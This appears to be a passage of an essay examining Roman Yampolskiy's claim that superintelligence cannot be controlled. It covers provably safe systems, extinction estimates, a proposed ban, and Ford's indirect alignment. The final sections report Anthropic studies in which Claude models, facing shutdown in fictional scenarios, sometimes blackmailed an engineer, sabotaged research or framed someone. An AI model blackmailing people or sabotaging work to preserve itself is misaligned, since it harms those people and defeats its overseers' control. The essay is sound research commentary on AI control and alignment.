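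Yampolskiy quotes an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who agrees that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but points out that people will design their own. Yampolskiy answers that this is correct in theory but unlikely in practice. About 10,000 people attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 attend its safety workshop, so he puts the share of safety-minded researchers at 1%. Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

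Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI, but the more serious problem with this reply is its use of Rice's theorem. In the theorem, "arbitrary" means that the method has to work for every possible program. A program written without regard for safety is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't imply that its safety is undecidable. The program may well be so tangled that nobody ever proves anything useful about it, but that is a practical reason to worry about careless developers rather than a mathematical limit.

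Yampolskiy seems to accept this now. He told Keating that designers could avoid the halting problem by choosing programs that halt, "so that's not the concern". He worries instead that a system which learns and improves itself will enter states that nobody foresaw and so nobody tested.

The physicist Matthew Fox (not Yampolskiy's co-author of the same surname) thinks others have applied Rice's theorem too broadly to arbitrary machines. His *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Harm depends on more than the program, since the same code might be harmless in a video game and lethal in a missile.

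Gumbau Mezquita tries to close the gap by applying Rice's theorem to self-modification. No method can decide, for every system that people have certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. The same objection applies here, since a designer could aim for the kind of system Yampolskiy and Fox wanted, in which every upgrade comes with a proof of safety. Such a system would have to reject many improvements that were safe but that nobody could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrificing generality, and he is right that they would limit the system. How much they would limit it is an engineering question that his theorem doesn't settle.

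### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) turned the idea of a program designed to be checked into a plan. They share Yampolskiy's low opinion of current safety methods and his habit of assuming an intelligent opponent. Under their plan, neural networks would discover new algorithms, but people would generally not deploy the networks themselves. An AI would rewrite what a network had learned as ordinary code and attach a formal proof that the code meets a specification. Computer chips would run only code with a valid proof. A machine that makes DNA would likewise operate only after checking a proof that the job was safe.

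The plan works only because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker that is only 300 lines of Python. It will reject a proof with a single wrong step, even if a superintelligence wrote it. Because the checker isn't smart at all, it directly challenges one of Yampolskiy's main arguments, which is that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is, so people would first need a controlled super-superintelligence.

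Yampolskiy was an early supporter of formal proofs for AI and still likes the research. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he calls a similar proposal by Tegmark, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others "wonderful research" but says it will never get people to 100%. A proof is only as reliable as whatever checks it, something must check the checker, and so on without end. His *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) also discusses this regress. Mathematicians have sometimes relied for years on published proofs that turned out to contain errors.

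The regress is real, but where people stop matters a good deal. They can stop at a checker short enough for hundreds of experts to read, and several teams can write their own versions and compare the results. They would also have to trust the hardware, which is harder to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably reliable hardware among the problems still to solve.

Yampolskiy also told Fridman that a 99.9% safe system will eventually fail if it makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. This would be right if each decision carried its own small risk, since even a one-in-a-billion risk per decision would cause about one failure a second. But a proof covers all the decisions at once. If people are 99.9% sure that the proof is sound, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it guarantees nothing, and this chance doesn't grow as the system makes more decisions. It is still far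 too high when everyone's life is at stake, but people can lower it by checking the proof again in other ways.

His point about the physical world is much stronger. Engineers can prove that a small, fixed program matches its design, but he says nobody knows how to prove things about the world outside the computer, including what people feel and want. Every proof about the world is a proof about a model of it, so a DNA machine that provably never makes anything on a list of known pathogens may still make a pathogen that isn't on the list.

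### Cheaper proofs and the meaning of "safe"

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for a small operating-system core called seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort". AI is now greatly reducing the effort these steps take. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate for automatically proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In a harder test, a person wrote only the specification, and an AI had to write both the code and the proof. The AI succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language made for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

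In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs. Yampolskiy told Keating that it would soon make no sense to use a human mathematician. In the same conversation, he objected that no human could verify a proof a billion pages long. A human would not need to verify such a proof if a reliable computer program could check it.

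A mathematician who asks an AI for a proof usually has an exact statement to prove, but nobody has an exact statement of what "safe" means. Specifications are easy to get wrong even for simple tasks. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

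The requirement "don't drive humanity extinct", Tegmark and Omohundro's own example, would be vastly harder to specify. Someone would have to define extinction in terms a computer can check, decide how indirectly a program may contribute to it, and say how much risk is acceptable. Tegmark and Omohundro set this problem aside and start with simpler specifications, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI, but people would then need a way to tell whether the AI's suggestions had left anything out.

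For now, proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for things people already know how to specify, such as encryption and access to computers. Tegmark's group is verifying the messaging app Signal. Work like this could make confinement much stronger by removing software flaws that an AI might use to escape, even if nobody can formally define safety for the AI itself.

It is also unclear how much of a network's knowledge an AI could turn into code. Tegmark conjectures that the share will grow as networks become more intelligent. If he is wrong, the verified programs will be weaker than the networks they came from, and developers will be tempted to run the networks instead.

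### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy argues that those who say control is possible should have to prove it, ideally by showing a working method. He told Hagens on The Great Simplification that he knows of no paper or patent describing how to control a superintelligence, and that he has yet to hear a real counterargument.

This is a reasonable rule for developers. A company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and a company building a superintelligence would put many more people at risk, most of whom never agreed to it. Yampolskiy can make this case without proving that control is impossible, because nobody has a method for controlling a superintelligence.

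But he also claims that a controllable superintelligence cannot exist, because "no such design is possible". This claim covers every possible design, so he has the burden of proof. The lack of a proof that control is possible is weak evidence that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who makes a similar point about early failures to solve a problem, and Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but neither the order to disobey nor Rice's theorem gives him one.

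Yampolskiy justifies his rule partly by saying that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but often they don't. For example, they spent decades looking for a fast test for prime numbers that was always correct, without proof that one existed, before three Indian computer scientists found one in 2002.

Yampolskiy told Keating that he had surveyed more than 50 impossibility results from different fields, and that his argument would still hold if someone disproved one of them, because none is crucial. That description fits a body of evidence but not a proof, which fails if any necessary step fails. The results are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them show only that no method meets every requirement in every case. For example, countries still hold elections even though Kenneth Arrow proved that no system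 for combining people's ranked preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

Yampolskiy writes that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible could definitively refute him. Such a proof would show that some controllable design exists, but a laboratory about to switch on a superintelligence would still need evidence about its own design.

Yampolskiy has defended two different policies. He told Keating he wants a pause until someone solves the control problem. The pause would become permanent only if he is right that nobody can solve it. This policy follows from placing the burden of proof on developers, and people who reject all his impossibility arguments could support it. The unconditional ban he called for on The Great Simplification requires the stronger claim that the problem can't be solved, which he hasn't proved.

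## Yampolskiy's pessimism and Ford's alternative

Yampolskiy did not start out thinking that control was impossible. His doctoral research was about security at online casinos, where poker bots had begun to appear. He told the interview show Triggernometry (2026) that his first worry was bots colluding to cheat human players. As the bots improved, detection methods did not always keep up. When he wrote with Fox, he was worried about much more than poker, but he still hoped for a machine that could prove each of its own upgrades safe.

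Yampolskiy told Hagens on The Great Simplification that it took him "almost a decade" to conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence. By his account, he reached this view gradually, deciding one after another that the tools control would need, such as explanation and prediction, were impossible. If the decade began with his 2011 paper, it ended at about the time he wrote *On Controllability of AI*. In January 2019, *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) still referred to superintelligent systems that "we are hoping to one day create".

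Yampolskiy now thinks the answer should have been obvious from the start. He says people without technical training accept it more readily than experts, who tend to ask for more grant money and time. He may well be right about the difference, but it has no bearing on whether the problem can be solved.

### The estimate of extinction

People often quote Yampolskiy as putting the risk of extinction at 99% or higher, but his interviewers supplied most of the figures. In 2024, Lex Fridman introduced him on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* as someone who put it at "99.99 and many more nines percent". When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligence would destroy human civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy gave no number and compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. On a later podcast, *Digital Disruption*, Geoff Nielson asked whether he put the chance of AI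 causing human extinction in the next hundred years at 99.99%, and he answered, "Keep adding nines." In September 2026, he told Hagens that the 99% figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence".

The last two answers describe different probabilities. Yampolskiy told Nielson that he stopped short of 100% because his argument might contain a mistake and because people might decide not to build a superintelligence. That estimate therefore allows for the chance that nobody builds one, whereas the figure he explained to Hagens assumes that somebody does.

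His first reason for doubt also makes 99.99% hard to defend. Suppose humanity would have an even chance of surviving if his argument were wrong. To be 99.99% sure of extinction, he would then have to be at least 99.98% sure the argument was right. Few people should be that sure of any long argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and the impossibility results he relies on don't prove his conclusion.

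Yampolskiy told Nielson, perhaps half joking, that he adds a nine to his probability of doom whenever he meets someone who expects doom for reasons independent of his own. But each added nine cuts the chance of survival by 90%, so each new reason would need to be 90% likely to doom humanity by itself.

People could also lose control of AI and still survive. Yampolskiy told Fridman that they might live on without deciding anything, "like animals in a zoo", which would be terrible. He argues that extinction is likely because a machine with no concern for people could kill them as a side effect. For example, it might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold. This makes extinction a serious possibility, but nobody can justify a probability of 99.99% without knowing a good deal about the machine's goals, and Yampolskiy thinks people can't predict what it would do.

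### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion rests on the idea that safety would have to last for ever. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it failed badly enough.
2. Once people have built one, it or its successors will keep running indefinitely.
3. Every year there is some chance of a failure that bad.
4. Therefore, sooner or later, such a failure will happen.

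The conclusion follows if the yearly risk r stays the same, because the chance of getting through n years is then (1 − r)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It doesn't follow if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to only 2% over all future time.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of getting through 100 years | Chance of getting through 1,000 years |
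|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 95% | 93% |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% |

Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to an unlimited total. The yearly risks in the third row do, but so slowly that humanity would still have an 87% chance of lasting a million years. For catastrophe to be 99.99% likely within a century, a constant risk would have to be about 9% a year. "It must fail in time" is a much weaker claim than "it will fail within a hundred years". Even the weaker claim depends on how the risk changes over time.

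The analogy with perpetual motion fails here. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law prevents the yearly risk posed by a machine from falling towards zero.

Yampolskiy also sets a stricter standard for safety than survival requires. He told Fridman that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made with "zero bugs" and keep it that way for a century or longer. Fridman objected that a system doing something unintended is very different from one killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's abilities. The worst possible damage does grow, but most bugs in a very powerful system could still be harmless.

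He thinks the risk won't fall because the system will keep changing itself, and criminals and hostile states will keep looking for weaknesses in it. He told Hagens that people have never managed to make a perfectly safe human being either, but humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person, which it couldn't do with something a million times smarter. He expects the gap in intelligence to keep growing, which would raise the risk.

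Yampolskiy says AI companies answer that AI will help them solve the problem. He treats this as an admission that they have no plan, which is partly fair. Lucas Perry, who interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute in 2021, described a more specific version, in which developers would increase a system's intelligence in small steps and use systems they already trusted to help check each new one. The checker would then be only slightly less capable than the system it checked, even as the systems' lead over people grew. Yampolskiy called this "a great proposal" but said that every step adds a chance of error. That is true, and the errors could build up unless the later, more capable checkers catch more mistakes than they introduce. Nobody has tried this with systems much smarter than people.

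Another reason to expect falling risk is that one year's risk probably isn't independent of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first superintelligence has goals that will lead it to kill everyone, and that otherwise it is safe for good. Humanity's chance of survival is then 90%, whether over a hundred years or ten thousand. A machine with bad goals might wait before acting, so a few quiet years would be little evidence of safety, but the delay wouldn't raise the total risk above 10%. Survival would depend almost entirely on the goals the machine starts with and whether it keeps them, as Yampolskiy and Fox believed in 2012.

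### A permanent ban

Yampolskiy thinks people should never build superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he told Hagens. "It has to be a permanent ban." He wants people to build narrow AI for particular problems instead. His usual example is protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A system built for this helped its makers win a Nobel Prize, but it can't drive a car or argue about philosophy, and a person decides when to use it and what for. Yampolskiy thinks such tools could deliver most of the medical and economic benefits people hope to get from superintelligence.

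He admits the border is vague. He told Nielson that a sufficiently advanced narrow system tends to become more general, or that someone could quickly repurpose it. He suggests limiting the training data, since a system that has seen nothing but chess is very unlikely to be able to design a virus. This would work well for chess and proteins but would be harder to apply to a system for curing cancer, which might need to know most of biology, including the parts useful for making weapons.

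A permanent ban would also have to be a perpetual safety machine. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban and builds a superintelligence, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If Yampolskiy is right about what happens next, one violation would be catastrophic. He told Hagens that "not doing things is very easy", but permanently stopping everyone else from building a superintelligence is not easy, particularly if the computing power required keeps getting cheaper. Yampolskiy requires that a controlled superintelligence never fail, so he can't just assume that a ban never will. A ban could still be much safer than building a superintelligence.

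He hopes that self-interest will sustain the ban. He describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone stopped. But if superintelligence would kill whoever built it, a company that knew this would gain nothing by building it first. The dilemma exists only for people who doubt his argument or who want the advantages of earlier systems. The hosts of Triggernometry raised the second motive, suggesting that a country that stops may lose to China while AI is still a weapon that people control. He agreed that better drones would win battles, but thinks this period will be very short. He also believes that China's leaders would accept a deal if the United States showed that it wasn't racing, and he cites talks between scientists from the two countries as a sign of this.

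### Whose values?

Even if a machine reliably kept the values people gave it, people would still have to decide which values those should be. Yampolskiy thinks nobody has explained what this would mean. If some method did combine the conflicting preferences of eight billion people, the result might still be dangerous. "Most people are not safe," he told Perry, because they behave well only within the moral code of their own time and place. Values also change. He is glad he no longer wants what he wanted at six, and humanity may one day feel the same about what it wants now.

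*Personal Universes* presents Yampolskiy's own answer to disagreement. He divides alignment into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes someone will solve the first problem, leaves the third aside, and proposes a way to avoid combining values. A superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe that fits their wishes and is detailed enough to pass for reality. One person could be a king, another could have dangerous adventures, and both could undo anything they regretted. People could visit each other's universes, or share one if they agreed on its values, with a "divorce" option if they fell out. They could also stay in ordinary reality.

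Separate virtual worlds would settle some disagreements, such as one over the temperature of a room, but they work less well when people care about the world outside their own experience. Yampolskiy told Fridman that two religions fighting over one holy site could each have a virtual copy, but believers usually want the actual place. Similarly, a mother wants her real daughter to be happy, and a convincing simulation would not give her that. Yampolskiy replies that people pay for fiction and that many would choose a pleasant illusion. Many would, but people who enjoy films rarely want to forget that they have a life outside the cinema.

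Perry raised the problem of a sadist whose ideal universe is full of victims. Yampolskiy suggested filling it with characters who act as if they were in pain but feel nothing. Perry pointed out that a sadist who wanted real victims would not get them. This seems like a good result, but it means the designers have put a moral rule above the user's preferences, and people would have to agree on that rule.

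The proposal also depends on the superintelligence that runs all the universes. The 2019 paper counts it as a benefit that any failure would affect only a simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants, which is true of a fault inside one universe. But a failure of the superintelligence could kill everybody, since it would control the computers and, for those who kept their bodies, the robots looking after them. The paper leaves the security of that system to future work. Yampolskiy now thinks nobody can control such a system, so by his own account personal universes could make people happier without making them safe.

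### Ford's alternative

Ford has written that control is not enough and that AI should come to care about the right things. He suggests that it might align to moral truths instead of human preferences, an approach he calls "indirect alignment". People would build a machine that tried to find out what is right and then did it, instead of writing down the correct values for it.

Ford's approach fits well with Yampolskiy's pessimism about control. If people will eventually lose control of a superintelligence, its behaviour afterwards matters most, and that depends on its values. Ford's approach also avoids preserving today's mistakes. If people in 1700 had built a machine that enforced their preferences forever, it would probably still be protecting slavery. Yampolskiy similarly fears an AI dictator, which, unlike a human one, would never die and could keep one set of values permanently.

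Indirect alignment can work only if moral truths exist, though. Moral realists think they do, and that these truths don't depend on what anyone believes. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *implications of moral realism on ai safety*, objects that the case for realism is weak. Among analytic philosophers who answered a 2020 survey, 62% favoured realism and 26% anti-realism, but the contributor sees this as a sign of trouble in the field, not as evidence for realism. Even if it were evidence, a 62% majority would give too little assurance to a designer whose plan needed moral truths. As a precaution, the designer could have the machine fall back on human preferences if it found no such truths.

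The machine would also have to act on the moral truths it found, and it might know them all without caring about any. Indirect alignment replaces a long list of values with a single one, the aim of doing what is right. That aim may be easier to specify, but somebody would still have to instill it in the machine. Indirect alignment also makes the result hard to check. If the machine announced a surprising moral discovery, people would have to work out whether it was right, mistaken or lying.

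No known recording shows Ford and Yampolskiy debating this, but Yampolskiy has answered a similar idea. He agreed with Perry that "suffering is bad" is true, so he isn't entirely sceptical about moral truth. But he said this wouldn't settle the matter, because people can know the truth and still reject it, as some do when they believe the earth is flat. He said that the "customer is always right", and that a superintelligence might discover that people are wrong about almost everything and make them miserable by acting on that discovery.

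His answer shows where the two differ. For Yampolskiy, a good outcome has to satisfy people, while on Ford's approach people's preferences could be wrong. Ford's approach carries a serious risk. Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if the right thing to do were to maximise pleasure, a machine that did the right thing might replace humanity with something better at feeling it. But Yampolskiy doesn't think every preference should be satisfied either, since he would refuse to give the sadist real victims. A plausible compromise is for the machine to do what people want within moral limits, which requires knowing both what people want and what is moral.

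### Whether good values carry over

Caring about the right things would help only if the machine still cared about them in situations its makers never tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In their tests, a model working on its own in a fictional company could serve its goals by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known scenario, it learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could serve its goals by sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

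Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting such temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice but had no tools to act with. Yet this training worked as well as the best training on the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

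The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the tests.

These results count against Yampolskiy's claim, made on Triggernometry in April 2026, that safety research had stopped at filters and lists of forbidden topics, which don't change the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues changed the model, and its behaviour improved in situations unlike the training. The results also modestly support Ford's idea that an AI should learn what matters rather than just what to avoid. But the model learned from a document that people at Anthropic wrote, so the experiments don't test whether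 an AI could discover moral truths. Also, a model that gives good reasons for its actions doesn't necessarily care about those reasons.

Other work at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which some methods carried over well but the most obvious one did not. Training a model on scenarios like the tests can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

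A superintelligence would need values that carried over much further. Giving advice and resisting temptation are different tasks, but people understand both and can recognise a bad answer. A superintelligence would have options nobody had thought of, and might be able to tell which situations were tests. Even a model that behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out catastrophic actions in untested situations, that they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models improve, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

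Lindsey's remark doesn't settle the matter in Yampolskiy's favour either, because it describes current methods. The best of these did far better than the obvious one on the same model, and nobody knows how much better future methods could do.
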